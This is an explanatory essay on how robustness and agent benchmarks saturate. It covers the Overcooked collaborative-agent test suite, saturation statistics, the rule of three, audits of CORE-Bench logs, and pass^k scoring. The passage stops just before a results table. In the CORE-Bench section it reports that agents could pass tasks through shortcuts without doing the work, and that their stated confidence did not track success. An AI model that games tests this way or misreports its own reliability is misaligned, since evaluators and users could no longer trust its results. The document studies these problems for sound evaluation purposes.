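# Saturated robustness benchmarks and harder human-in-the-loop measures

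## What a robustness test suite for agents checks

A robustness test suite is a fixed set of situations for testing an agent, each with a rule for whether the agent passes. An agent here means any learned system that chooses its actions step by step, such as a program that plays a game or a language model that operates software tools. Robustness is how well the agent behaves in situations, or with partners, unlike those in its training. The situations in the suite are deliberately unusual, because the typical runs that ordinary benchmarks average over would seldom include them.

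As developers improve their agents, most agents come to pass most of the tests in a suite of this kind. The scores then no longer separate better agents from worse ones or reveal failures, although failures may well remain. People disagree about what evaluators should do at that stage, and most proposals involve more human work. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) raised the question about agents for a cooking game in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*. Their suite is a useful place to start because it is small enough to describe almost completely.

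### The game

The game is Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the commercial video game *Overcooked*. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced it. Two cooks share a small kitchen on a grid, with dispensers that never run out of onions or dishes. A soup needs three onions in a pot and takes 20 timesteps to cook. One of the cooks then has to put it in a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points, whoever did the work. At every timestep a cook can move up, down, left or right, stand still, or "interact", which does whatever the tile in front allows, such as dropping an onion into a pot. Much of the difficulty depends on the kitchen's layout, since the cooks collide in cramped layouts and neither can serve a soup alone in some others.

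The shared reward makes this a different problem from chess or Go. In a competitive game, a player who plans for the opponent's best reply does at least as well as expected if the opponent makes a mistake. In a toy example from Carroll and colleagues, such a player expects 3 points and gets 7 after the opponent errs. When the players share a reward, planning for a perfect partner backfires if the partner makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, the player expects 8 points, but the partner errs and both get 1.

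Self-play, which trains an agent with copies of itself, builds in this assumption. Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents scored very well with their own copies and much worse with a simulated human partner, a program that stands in for a person during training or testing. They made their simulated partners by behaviour cloning. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people on each layout, then trained a model to predict, from the state of the kitchen, which of the six actions the person took. They used half of the recordings to build a model for training agents and the other half to build a separate model for evaluating them. Trials with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

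### Why average reward hides rare failures

The usual measure of such an agent is its average reward over a batch of games. *Into the Minds of the Chefs* (Ruhdorfer, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Stuttgart, shows what this average can conceal. In a layout where one cook stands closer to the onions and the other closer to the serving counter, self-play agents settled into fixed roles. The cook on the right only filled pots, and the cook on the left only delivered. One of these agents averaged 308.3 points with a copy of itself. Ruhdorfer then paired it with a simple script that only put onions in pots. The pair averaged 327.1 points with the script in one starting position, but 0.0 with the positions swapped, because neither cook delivered any soup. The average over both positions is about 164 points, which looks respectable even though the pair scored nothing in half the games.

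That failure was frequent, and rare ones are harder to catch. If a situation turns up in a fraction *p* of games, the chance that *n* independent games all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A batch of 100 evaluation games will miss a once-in-a-thousand-games situation about nine times in ten. If the situation does turn up, and the agent ruins a game that would have earned 200 points, the batch average drops by only 2 points, which is easy to mistake for noise. But if a hundred thousand players each play one game with the same agent, it will meet the situation about a hundred times. Situations that ordinary play or random sampling would seldom reach are called edge cases.

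A bigger batch helps with the arithmetic, but the games people will play with a released agent do not exist yet. People adjust to what an agent does. A player who sees the agent deliver every soup may stop fetching dishes, and one who keeps bumping into it may stand back and wait. These adjustments produce kitchen situations and partner habits that are missing from recordings of two people playing together. Knott and colleagues conclude that the true mix of situations is never available before release, because release changes the mix. Hiring people to play with the agent only partly solves this. A study of any affordable size will miss most rare cases, and in the researchers' preliminary trials, differences between players obscured the signal.

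### Sorting the odd cases

Software engineers face a similar problem, since a faulty program often gives the right output for nearly every input. They therefore write unit tests, each of which pairs an input that seems likely to cause trouble with the output a correct program would give. Knott and colleagues applied this idea to agents. Each of their tests is a specific situation in the game with a known right response.

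They looked for edge cases in the states the kitchen can be in (where the cooks stand, what they hold, and what is in the pots and on the counters) and in the partner's policy, the rule by which the partner picks its next action. A test measures *state robustness* if the right response would stay roughly the same with a different partner in the same situation. For example, suppose a pot still needs an onion, the partner is already holding a dish, and the agent is in the best position to fetch the onion. The agent should fetch it whatever kind of player the partner is.

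A test measures *agent robustness* if the right response depends on the partner. In one such test, the agent is standing in the way of a partner who is carrying a finished soup to the serving counter. A more flexible partner might step around the agent or hand the job over, but this one keeps heading for the counter no matter what, so the agent has to move aside.

The suite has a separate category, *agent robustness with memory*, for tests in which the agent would need the history of play to tell what sort of partner it has. A person who has left the keyboard looks the same as one who is about to move until they have stayed still for several timesteps. In the standard example, the partner stands idle beside a soup it is well placed to serve, and the agent passes if it takes over and delivers the soup.

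### Writing the tests

For each category, Knott and colleagues first brainstormed general situations, such as soups that somebody cooked and never served, counters full of stray objects, an agent stuck with a useless item, or a partner who is an expert, is a beginner or has wandered off. They then narrowed each situation down to one or two concrete set-ups in which any person, given time to think, would see what the agent ought to do. Each test consists of a set-up, the correct behaviour and a time limit. They dropped a situation if they could not find an unambiguous version of it, which happened fairly rarely.

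Each set-up then needs several variants, with the cooks and the loose objects in slightly different places. Software engineers are usually satisfied with one or two tests per situation, but learned agents behave less regularly than ordinary programs, and a change that should be irrelevant, such as moving an onion one tile along the counter, can turn a pass into a failure. Averaging over variants reduces the effect of luck. The number of variants grows quickly. When Ruhdorfer later adapted the suite to two other layouts, 15 tests became 112 variants.

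In the last step, Knott and colleagues trained several agents, watched them play, and played with them, deliberately putting the kitchen into odd states and behaving in ways people seldom would. The failures they saw suggested further situations, which they narrowed down in the same way as before. This step relies most on human ingenuity, and it is the one with no natural stopping point. The resulting suite had ten kinds of test.

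| Category | Situation | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| State | A finished soup is sitting on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| State | A dish or onion that the agent needs is on a counter | Pick it up |
| State | The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it down on a counter |
| State | The agent starts in an unlikely place | Adapt and play on |
| State | The counters hold an unlikely number of objects | Play on as usual |
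| Agent | The partner blocks the dispenser that the agent needs | Take the object from a counter instead |
| Agent | Both cooks hold the same object and the partner is closer to using it | Put the agent's own object down |
| Agent | The agent is in the partner's path | Move out of the way |
| Agent, with memory | The partner never moves | Take over the partner's tasks |
| Agent, with memory | The partner acts at random | Take over the partner's tasks |

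The checks are simple enough that a child who knew the rules would probably pass most of them, so a low score is fairly easy to interpret.

### Checking the suite on a planner

As a sanity check that the hand-picked tests were fair and possible to pass, Knott and colleagues ran the suite on a planning agent they had designed by hand. At each timestep, the planner lists the jobs that need doing, such as putting an onion in a pot or delivering a soup, selects one, and takes a step towards it. They call it a Theory of Mind agent, after the psychologists' term for reasoning about other people's mental states, because some of its settings control how far it takes its partner's likely next job into account. With its most capable settings, the planner scored 86% on the state tests, 95% on the agent tests and 75% on the agent tests with memory.

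The 75% is surprising because the planner keeps no record of past play, apart from a rule that makes it move at random after it has been stuck for a while. Its designers had expected it to do badly on the memory tests. They took the overall result as a sign that the tests capture reasonable behaviour, which seems right. But it also means that an agent can pass most of the memory tests by doing the next useful job, without working out anything about its partner, so a high score on them is weak evidence of memory. The same people also wrote both the planner and the tests, so some agreement between the two is to be expected.

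### The experiment

Knott and colleagues had developed the method on the 2019 kitchen layouts and worried that it might suit them too well, so they designed four new layouts for the main experiment. *Bottleneck* has a narrow corridor that fits one cook at a time. *Room* is a large open space and fairly easy. In *Center Objects*, the quickest route runs through a middle section that usually has room for only one cook. In *Center Pots*, the pots are hard to get around. Online workers supplied between 28 and 31 usable two-person games for each layout.

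All the agents tested were trained with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to get more reward. They trained with simulated human partners and could use memory of earlier timesteps. The experimenters ran each training recipe five times with different random seeds. They scored each agent by its average success rate over 50 rollouts (runs of the agent from a given starting situation) on the unit tests.

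They compared this score with the agent's *validation reward*, the average reward it earned with 20 simulated partners that it had not trained with. Ten of these were behaviour-cloning models, built from recordings that the experimenters had kept out of training. The other ten were versions of the planner with settings chosen for variety. Validation reward, which most researchers would have reported, served as the baseline. If it correlated closely with the test scores, the suite would add little.

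Validation reward often did not reflect how well agents did on the tests. The starkest case is in an appendix to the paper, where Knott and colleagues give results for the simulated partners themselves. Planners with settings fitted to the human recordings averaged a validation reward of 77.7, close to the 71.8 of the best behaviour-cloning models, a gap of about 8%. Yet the planners passed 81% of the state tests and the cloned models 21%. The planners also did better on the agent tests (74% against 45%) and the tests with memory (53% against 29%), though by smaller margins.

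Among the trained agents, test scores and validation reward diverged most clearly after a change to the training called diverse starts. Normally every practice game begins from the same kind of tidy opening, so an agent that has found a good routine has no incentive to explore further and may fail when a few irrelevant dishes are on the counter. With diverse starts, each practice game begins from a state sampled from recordings of people playing together, which gives the agent experience of messier kitchens. Test scores rose notably, while validation reward stayed level or fell. A researcher relying on reward would have discarded a change that made the agents better at handling unusual situations, at least as the suite measures it.

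In the full paper, agents improved on both state and agent tests, while reward was unchanged for those trained with cloned partners and lower for those trained with planners. In a conference abstract from the same year, however, Knott and colleagues name the state and memory tests as the ones that improved, and attribute the loss of reward to training with 20 partners instead of one. On *Center Pots*, agents trained with a planner did worse on the agent tests after training with diverse starts. The broad finding still holds, but it would be unwise to rely on the result for any single test category.

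The two measures also diverged in the other direction. Training with a mixed group of ten cloned models and ten planners, rather than 20 cloned models, significantly raised validation reward but left the test scores about the same. Knott and colleagues suspect that this is mostly because the validation group was also an equal mix of those two types, so the agents had already trained with the kinds of partner used in validation. The whole gain came from the *Bottleneck* layout. Sometimes the measures agreed, as when training with a group of cloned models instead of a single one improved both.

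The experiment shows that the suite and the average reward measure different things. It does not show which better predicts how an agent would behave with real people after release, because every partner in the main experiment was a program.

### The scores, then and since

No trained agent in the 2021 experiment scored above 65%, so Knott and colleagues thought the suite would remain a useful measure "for the foreseeable future".

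Within about two years, newer agents had taken up part of that room for improvement. Ruhdorfer ran the adapted tests on agents trained with newer methods, which first build a varied population of partners and then train one agent to play well with all of them. The best results were about 61% on state tests, 84% on agent tests and 84% on agent tests with memory. Different agents achieved these results, and the layouts differed from those of 2021, so they are only loosely comparable with the 65%. The 84% on agent tests is also less impressive than it looks, because an agent that moved entirely at random passed 53% of them on the same layout. Several of those tests only require the agent to get out of the partner's way, which random movement presumably often does by accident. The random agent passed none of the state tests, and even the best of the newer agents failed about four in ten of them.

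Overcooked agents have advanced a good deal since 2021, when every agent trained for one particular kitchen and Knott and colleagues wrote that true robustness would arguably require varied layouts. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination, meaning cooperation with a partner never met in training. The paper's own agent trains across a stream of computer-generated kitchens with a varied set of partners. Seventy-three people played with it and with five rival agents on two of the original 2019 layouts. It earned the highest average reward, although it had never trained on either layout and four of the five rivals had. Players also rated it the most adaptable. These results measure ordinary play, which unit tests were meant to supplement, so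 they don't show how the agent would cope with a counter full of stray dishes or a partner who has walked away.

Knott and colleagues wrote that a perfect score on these tests would not imply a robust agent, because the tests do not cover every possible situation and agents may fail in other ways. They expected the suite to grow as people found or imagined new failures, and they made the tests public in a form that others could extend. They wrote only one sentence about what should happen once agents routinely score highly, proposing that researchers consider how to "use additional human effort to create even better robustness metrics", but did not say what form that effort should take.

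## How to tell that a test suite is saturated

A test suite can become saturated in two ways. It may stop ranking the best agents, because their scores are so close that luck could explain the differences. It may also stop revealing failures, because agents pass almost every test. The two often happen around the same time, but either can happen alone. Suppose five agents each fail a different 20 tests out of 100. The suite cannot rank them, but each developer has 20 failures to investigate. Now suppose one agent passes all 100 tests and the others pass about 80. The suite clearly separates the best agent from the rest, but its developer learns nothing about where it will fail.

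For robustness, running out of failures is the more serious problem. Someone deciding whether to release a cooking agent needs to know what it will do when its partner wanders off, and beating four other agents doesn't show that. Rankings help in choosing between training methods, which is mostly what Knott and colleagues used their suite for. But a tie is easy to notice, whereas a perfect score looks the same whether the agent has no failures left or the tests miss them.

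### Saturation and stagnation

Most research on saturation is about ranking, and researchers define saturation differently. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counts a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches 80% accuracy. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated if the gap between the best model and the median one is under 5% of the possible score range. Neither rule accounts for whether the gaps between models are larger than chance would produce.

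In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define a benchmark as saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the top models are indistinguishable but their scores are not yet close to the ceiling, the benchmark has *stagnated*. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) had already noted that a best score that had stopped rising could mean that the technology had stopped improving, researchers had lost interest, or the benchmark had reached its ceiling.

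A benchmark can stop ranking the best agents before they have solved all its tasks, as has happened with SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark gives an agent a reported problem from a real software project and runs tests on the agent's fix. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) found that the top ten agents solve between 76% and 80% of the tasks, and that no two of them differ significantly. The largest gap between adjacent agents in the ranking is 1.4 points, while the paper's statistical test needs a gap of about 6.3 points to detect a difference reliably. Two years earlier, the top ten spanned 19.2 points. This is stagnation rather than a shortage of unsolved tasks, since each agent still fails at least a fifth of the tasks and 9% are solved by none of the ten.

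SWE-Bench Pro V2, a benchmark of the same type, is saturated by both the 80% rule and the median rule, but it still ranks the top systems, although it can't separate the first from the second. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top five systems solve between 95.6% and 99.4% of the benchmark's 642 tasks, and that the median of the 11 systems tested is only 3.9 points below the best. Yet the leader failed about 4 tasks and the fifth system about 28, and their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Near the ceiling, it helps to compare failures rather than passes, because a sevenfold difference in failures can look like a few points on the leaderboard. The leader's developers now have very few failures to study.

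### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues express the first half of their definition as a number between 0 and 1. They calculate it starting from the standard error of a score, which is roughly how much the score would typically change if the test used different items of the same kind. For a model that gets a fraction *s* of *n* independent items right, the usual formula for the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*).

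They replace *n* with an *effective size*, *n*^α, where α is set between 0 and 1. Their default is 0.5, the square root, so 400 items count as 20. The benchmarks they studied range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the full *n*, the largest ones would have tiny standard errors and would seem unsaturated mainly because of their size.

The next step is the standard error of the gap between the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅:

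SE = √( *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*n*^α + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/*n*^α )

Dividing the gap by this standard error gives *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE, and the index is exp(−*R*²). If the five models score the same, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the standard error, the index falls quickly towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call values under 0.01 very low, those up to 0.3 low, up to 0.7 moderate, up to 0.9 high, and above 0.9 very high.

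Suppose the best agent scores 0.97 on a suite of 400 tests and the fifth best scores 0.93. The two products are 0.0291 and 0.0651, which add up to 0.0942. The rest depends on α:

| α | Effective size | Standard error of the gap | *R* | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.069 | 0.58 | 0.71 | High |
| 1 | 400 | 0.015 | 2.61 | 0.001 | Very low |

The same scores can come out as highly saturated or hardly saturated, depending on the value of α that the user chooses. With α at 1, the calculation is the ordinary one for independent items, and most statisticians would accept a gap of 2.6 standard errors as real. Akhtar and colleagues tried both settings on their own benchmarks. The order from most to least saturated stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same label. The index is therefore reasonable for comparing benchmarks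 but a poor basis for declaring a particular suite saturated. Anyone who uses it to do so should at least report α and the ordinary standard error.

The labels are also more lenient than they sound. A gap of 1.96 standard errors, the conventional threshold for a significant difference, gives an index of about 0.02. Across most of the "low" band, therefore, the difference between the first and fifth models is not significant by that standard, if one takes the effective size at face value.

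A robustness suite of *n* items arguably amounts to fewer than *n* independent tests. The 112 variants that Ruhdorfer ran in Overcooked came from only 15 tests, and an agent that fails with the onion on one tile will often fail with it on the next, so the variants hold less information than 112 unrelated tests would. Even if they were all independent, with one pass or fail each, two agents scoring around 90% would need to be about 8 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant. Hand-written suites are usually small, so they can become unable to rank good agents well before those agents pass every test.

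The formula also treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of tests, which has the opposite effect. But all the agents take the same tests and tend to fail the same hard ones. Comparing two agents test by test removes much of this shared noise, so Dong and colleagues use a paired version of the index. They divide the average gap between the first and fifth agents by the standard deviation of the test-by-test differences, then multiply by *n*^¼, the square root of the effective size when α is 0.5. This version requires each agent's result on every test, which many leaderboards don't publish.

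### What the index leaves out

Neither version can distinguish saturation from stagnation, because the index measures only how close together the top scores are. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far in place of a true ceiling, so the best model is at the "ceiling" by definition. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models in their data scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index is 0.92. On LiveBench, which its maintainers refresh regularly so that models can't learn the answers in advance, the top five were about one point apart at around 79%, and the index is even higher, at 0.99. Akhtar and colleagues had to look at the scores themselves to interpret the LiveBench result as stagnation.

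Scores alone may not be enough either, because the highest achievable score can be below 100%. If a tenth of the tests reject correct answers, an agent that never makes a mistake will score about 90%. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an extreme example from CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. A researcher then found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs to the benchmark, and with a less restrictive program around the model, the score rose to 95%. If several models had stalled at around 40% before the repairs, people could easily have blamed the models' limits.

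### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks for language models. They took most of the benchmarks from AI developers' reports and highly cited papers, and 23 researchers recorded properties such as age, size, languages and how the test items were created. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were very high. These counts depend on the default α. With α at 1, every index would be the same or lower, so fewer benchmarks would reach high saturation.

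When the researchers analysed all the properties together, age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so. In an analysis of age alone, the trend was modest and not statistically significant, with 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years highly saturated, against 55% of those more than five years old. The effect of size is partly built into the formula, because *n* appears in the standard error and a larger benchmark with identical scores therefore gets a lower index. Using more items does make small differences easier to detect, but the correlation is not independent evidence for the advice to do so.

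Several common precautions showed no clear benefit. Benchmarks that ask for free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. The researchers found no detectable benefit from keeping test items private, and they treat this as evidence that public benchmarks don't saturate faster. That conclusion seems too strong, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private and only a very large benefit would have been detectable.

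Some evidence suggested that expert curation helps limit saturation. Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and a few of the older ones, such as BIG-Bench Hard, could still separate the top models in the study's data. However, the crowdsourced benchmarks were older as a group, so age may explain part of the difference. Akhtar and colleagues also mention, as a qualitative observation, benchmarks that people keep renewing with items current models get wrong.

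None of the 60 benchmarks is a robustness suite for agents. Most consist of questions and written answers, though a handful, such as SWE-bench, test agents. The statistical point about size should also apply to a suite like the one for Overcooked, but the effect of age may not. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that age matters because developers repeatedly optimise for the same fixed target, although their data can't confirm this. Developers probably optimise much less for a little-used research suite than for a benchmark that companies routinely cite in their release notes.

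### Whether the remaining failures are real

Somebody has to read the failed runs to find out whether a suite still reveals failures by the agents, because near the ceiling a growing share turn out to be faults in the tests. Before releasing SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues ran four agent set-ups on all 731 tasks of the older version and had a language model read each failed run and decide whether the agent or the task was at fault. In one task, the instructions told the agent to fall back on the name of an application's folder. Two set-ups did so and reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample" because the original programmer's code removed the ending, which the instructions didn't mention.

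After further audits and a review by engineers, Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. About half of those changes were to the grading set-up or software environment rather than the instructions or tests, so the figure does not mean that two-thirds of the tasks were wrongly specified. But an evaluator who counted failures on the older version without reading them would have overestimated how much the agents still got wrong. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes the same pattern in CORE-Bench, where some faults became apparent only after agents were scoring near the top.

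Wrong passes are harder to spot, because people have less reason to look at them. Using results from a stricter set of tests for SWE-bench Verified, Dong and colleagues found that 17.7% of the median agent's passing fixes failed the stricter tests. If those tests are right, an agent with an official score of 78% and a typical share of wrong passes would have a true score of about 64%. A suite can therefore miss many failures long before its scores reach the ceiling. Overcooked has a milder version of this problem, since an agent moving at random could pass about half of Ruhdorfer's agent tests.

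### What a clean record proves

If the tests are sound and an agent passes every one, we can, under certain conditions, put an upper limit on its failure rate. The formula for missing a rare situation applies here too, with *p* now standing for the agent's failure rate. The probability that *n* independent trials all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the failure rate were any higher, the probability of seeing at least one failure would have been 95% or more.

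This is the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to doctors and surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications, and said it is valid for more than 30 patients. For an agent, 300 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 1%. An evaluator needs about 3,000 such trials to lower that limit to 0.1%.

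The rule also holds only if the checks would catch every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining the results of medical studies, advises researchers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm before interpreting a count of zero. The same applies to tests of agents. If the checks catch only half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles, so 300 clean trials are compatible with a rate as high as 2%.

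More importantly for robustness suites, the trials have to be random draws from the situations the claim is about. Hand-picked tests cover only situations their designers thought of, so 300 passes on them don't establish any limit on how often the agent will fail in ordinary play. The true failure rate could be far below 1%, because the tests concentrate on odd situations that seldom come up, or far above 1%, if the designers missed a fairly common situation.

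The rule does work for a single test. If an agent passes one Overcooked test in 50 runs out of 50, and chance makes the runs really differ, its failure rate in that set-up with that partner is probably below 6%. But 50 clean runs on each of ten tests are not 500 random samples of the whole game, so they don't justify an upper limit of 0.6% on its failure rate across the game.

Random sampling therefore gives a limit on the failure rate but seldom reaches the edge cases. Hand-picked tests reach some of them but give no limit. Evaluators can partly solve this by writing a procedure that generates odd kitchens, such as ones with a random number of dishes on random counters, and sampling from it. The limit then applies to kitchens generated that way. Even for ordinary games, the limit applies only to the mix of players and situations in the sample, and as Knott and colleagues argued, releasing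 an agent changes that mix.

### When saturation is good news

A saturated suite may still be sound. Akhtar and colleagues describe saturation as neutral, because if a benchmark is valid and the top models converge near its ceiling, they may have mastered the task. For a robustness suite, that is the desired outcome. In 2021 no trained agent scored above 65% on the Overcooked tests. If agents now passed them all without having trained on those exact set-ups, that would be real progress in handling stray dishes and idle partners, though it wouldn't show how well they handle other situations.

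Anthropic distinguishes capability tests from regression tests. Capability tests should start with a low pass rate and give developers something to work towards, while regression tests check that an agent can still do what it used to do and should stay close to 100%. Once an agent passes a capability suite nearly every time, its developers can keep running it as a regression suite and watch for drops in the score, which signal that a recent change has broken something. Saturation is a problem mainly when people keep using the suite to measure progress in capability, and treat differences within the noise as improvements or a perfect score as proof that no failures remain.

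## The case for keeping a saturated suite and measuring more with it

When agents saturate a benchmark, developers usually retire it and build a harder one. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* calls this "retire-and-replace" and argues that it throws away information. On this view, only accuracy has saturated, and the same tasks can still show how much an agent costs to run, how consistently it succeeds, how it fails and whether its passes are genuine. A harder benchmark mostly adds another accuracy figure, which will also saturate.

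The researchers accept that harder benchmarks may suit developers who want to compare the accuracy of their models, but they are more concerned with people who have to decide whether to rely on an agent for real work. Their answer to the question Knott and colleagues left open is to spend the additional human effort on reading what agents did and measuring it in more ways.

### Reading the logs of CORE-Bench

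The evidence comes from CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in reproducing scientific results. In each task, the agent gets the code, data and instructions file from a published study in computer science, medicine or the social sciences. It has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as which group in a chart has the highest median.

After agents scored close to the maximum, the researchers went through the agents' logs, which record every command an agent gave and every output it received. A language model searched the logs for three kinds of problem: runs marked wrong in which the agent had solved the task, runs marked right in which the agent had skipped the work, and answers that were already in a file. The researchers then read the failed and flagged runs themselves.

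Thirty-one of the 45 tasks had problems. Fifteen contained errors: seven had graders that rejected acceptable answers, four were impossible to solve (one needed data from a dead web address), three had unclear or mistaken questions, and one had a question about the highest value on an axis when the expected answer was the lowest. Twenty tasks, including four of the fifteen with errors, allowed a shortcut. In one, the agent could skip the analysis and count the rows marked "TRUE" in a spreadsheet. In another, it could guess the label of a blue line from the order in which the plotting software assigns colours.

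Most of these problems went unnoticed with weaker agents, which typically got stuck on conflicting software versions. Few of them got far enough to find a shortcut or to give a correct answer that the grader would reject. This is a good reason not to discard a benchmark as soon as it saturates, because that is when its logs are most useful for checking the tests. The logs are less useful for assessing the agents, although they do show that some earlier passes and failures were undeserved.

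### What else the repaired version measured

The researchers removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added 10 new ones of the same kind. Agents saturated the resulting 39-task version too. Of 20 agent set-ups, the best solved every task and five others missed only one.

The researchers also assembled 19 tasks from mostly new fields: ten from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. The top five of 12 agents were again statistically tied, and the researchers conclude that saturation carries over to other disciplines. The tie is weak evidence because, with so few tasks, the test could distinguish the first agent from the fifth only if their scores differed by about 29 points. Every agent solved at least 16 of the 19 tasks, which is more persuasive. However, all 12 agents used OpenAI's Codex CLI as their scaffold, the program that lets a language model run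 commands and read files.

Agents with equal accuracy still differed in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex at medium reasoning effort and GPT-5.4 at high effort both solved 38 of the 39 tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less.

To measure consistency, the researchers ran five OpenAI models another five times each, and the most accurate model was also the most consistent. After each run, they asked the agent how confident it was in its answer. The agents passed 93% of the time, but their average stated confidence was only 32%, and no agent's confidence distinguished its successes from its failures better than chance. These ratings therefore wouldn't help a user decide which answers to check, and an accuracy score doesn't reveal that problem.

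Agents with the same accuracy also failed in different ways. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks with each of two scaffolds, CORE-Agent and OpenCode. It failed seven tasks with each scaffold, but only one task with both. Across all the models tested with OpenCode, every failure was a timeout, a software installation problem or the agent giving up. With CORE-Agent, the most common failure was calculating or reporting the wrong quantity. Developers can act on this detail. But these agents were some way below the maximum score. The top agents each failed one task or none, which is too few failures to categorize, so a saturated suite provides little data for this analysis.

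A single accuracy figure can also be a poor measure of a model because results depend on the scaffold. GPT-5.4 at medium effort solved 95% of the tasks with Codex CLI and 51% with CORE-Agent. Even two versions of Codex CLI gave very different results with an older model, GPT-5.1.

### Measuring how much an agent helps people

The researchers tested in a separate experiment whether an agent helps someone do this work. They chose 20 papers, ten award-winning ones in machine learning and ten in social science, and selected one published result from each to reproduce. Five evaluators attempted ten papers each, half of them with Codex CLI running GPT-5.4 and half without any generative AI. The researchers randomised which evaluator worked on each paper and whether they used the agent, but ensured that every paper was attempted at least once with it and once without. This gave 25 sessions with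 the agent and 25 without, each limited to three hours.

To account for differences in paper difficulty and evaluator speed, the researchers modelled the logarithm of a session's length as the sum of a term for the paper, a term for the evaluator and a term for working without the agent. They estimated the last term at 0.7485, which means unaided sessions lasted e^0.7485, or 2.11, times as long as sessions with the agent. Only five people took part, and the standard error implies a 95% range of very roughly 1.6 to 2.8. The estimate is probably too low, because five unaided sessions reached the three-hour limit and no session with the agent did.

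The five evaluators were co-authors of the study, knew when they were using the agent, and all had master's degrees in data science. They had no independently verified answers to check their results against, so the experiment measured speed but not correctness. Someone who reproduces a result by hand may also learn things about the code that a comparison of times doesn't capture.

There was also little collaboration in 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, because the evaluator started the agent and it did the rest. Those sessions mostly compare an agent working alone with a person working alone. They provide little evidence of how well the agent works with a partner, which is the ability the Overcooked tests are meant to measure.

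### Succeeding every time

An average success rate of 97% can describe two different agents. One might always succeed on 97% of the tasks and always fail the rest, while the other might have a 97% chance of succeeding on each task. Evaluators can tell them apart by running each task several times and measuring both *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k*, the chance that all *k* succeed.

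Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability 0.97 on each independent attempt. Its pass@4 is 1 − 0.03⁴, which is above 0.999999. Its pass^4 is 0.97⁴, or about 0.885, so more than a tenth of sets of four attempts will include at least one failure. pass@k is the better guide when someone can check the attempts and keep a good one, as a programmer can by running tests, and pass^k is better when each attempt has consequences, as when an agent changes a customer's booking.

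To estimate either measure, an evaluator makes *n* runs of a task and counts the successes, *c*. The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible choices of *k* runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For pass@k, the evaluator works out the share of choices that contain only failures and subtracts it from 1:

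pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Pass^4 would be easy to apply to a suite like the one for Overcooked. Suppose one cooking agent passes 45 of 50 runs on each of ten tests, while another passes all 50 runs on nine tests and none on the tenth. Both average 90%, but the first agent's pass^4 is about 65% and the second's is 90%. The second agent's developer knows which test to investigate, whereas the first agent may fail on any of them. The higher pass^4 doesn't make the second agent safer to release, though, since it fails one test every time.

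### Sixteen correct answers in a row

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind, 2026) applies these measures to questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote 544 questions in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, layout or the order of clauses but need the same reasoning. These are single questions rather than agent tasks, but the scoring would work the same way for agents.

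Each model answered every question six times. The main score, *family pass^4*, is the chance that 16 answers, four to each question in a family, are all correct. For a question with *c* correct answers out of six, pass^4 is C(*c*, 4)/15, which is 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four, and 0 for three or fewer. The family's score is the product of these values for its four questions, and the model's score is the average over all 136 families.

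The top five models got between 96% and 98% of single attempts right, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. The table shows three of those five and Claude Fable 5.2, which ranked ninth. The third column shows the pass^4 a model would have if it were equally likely to fail every question and its failures were independent.

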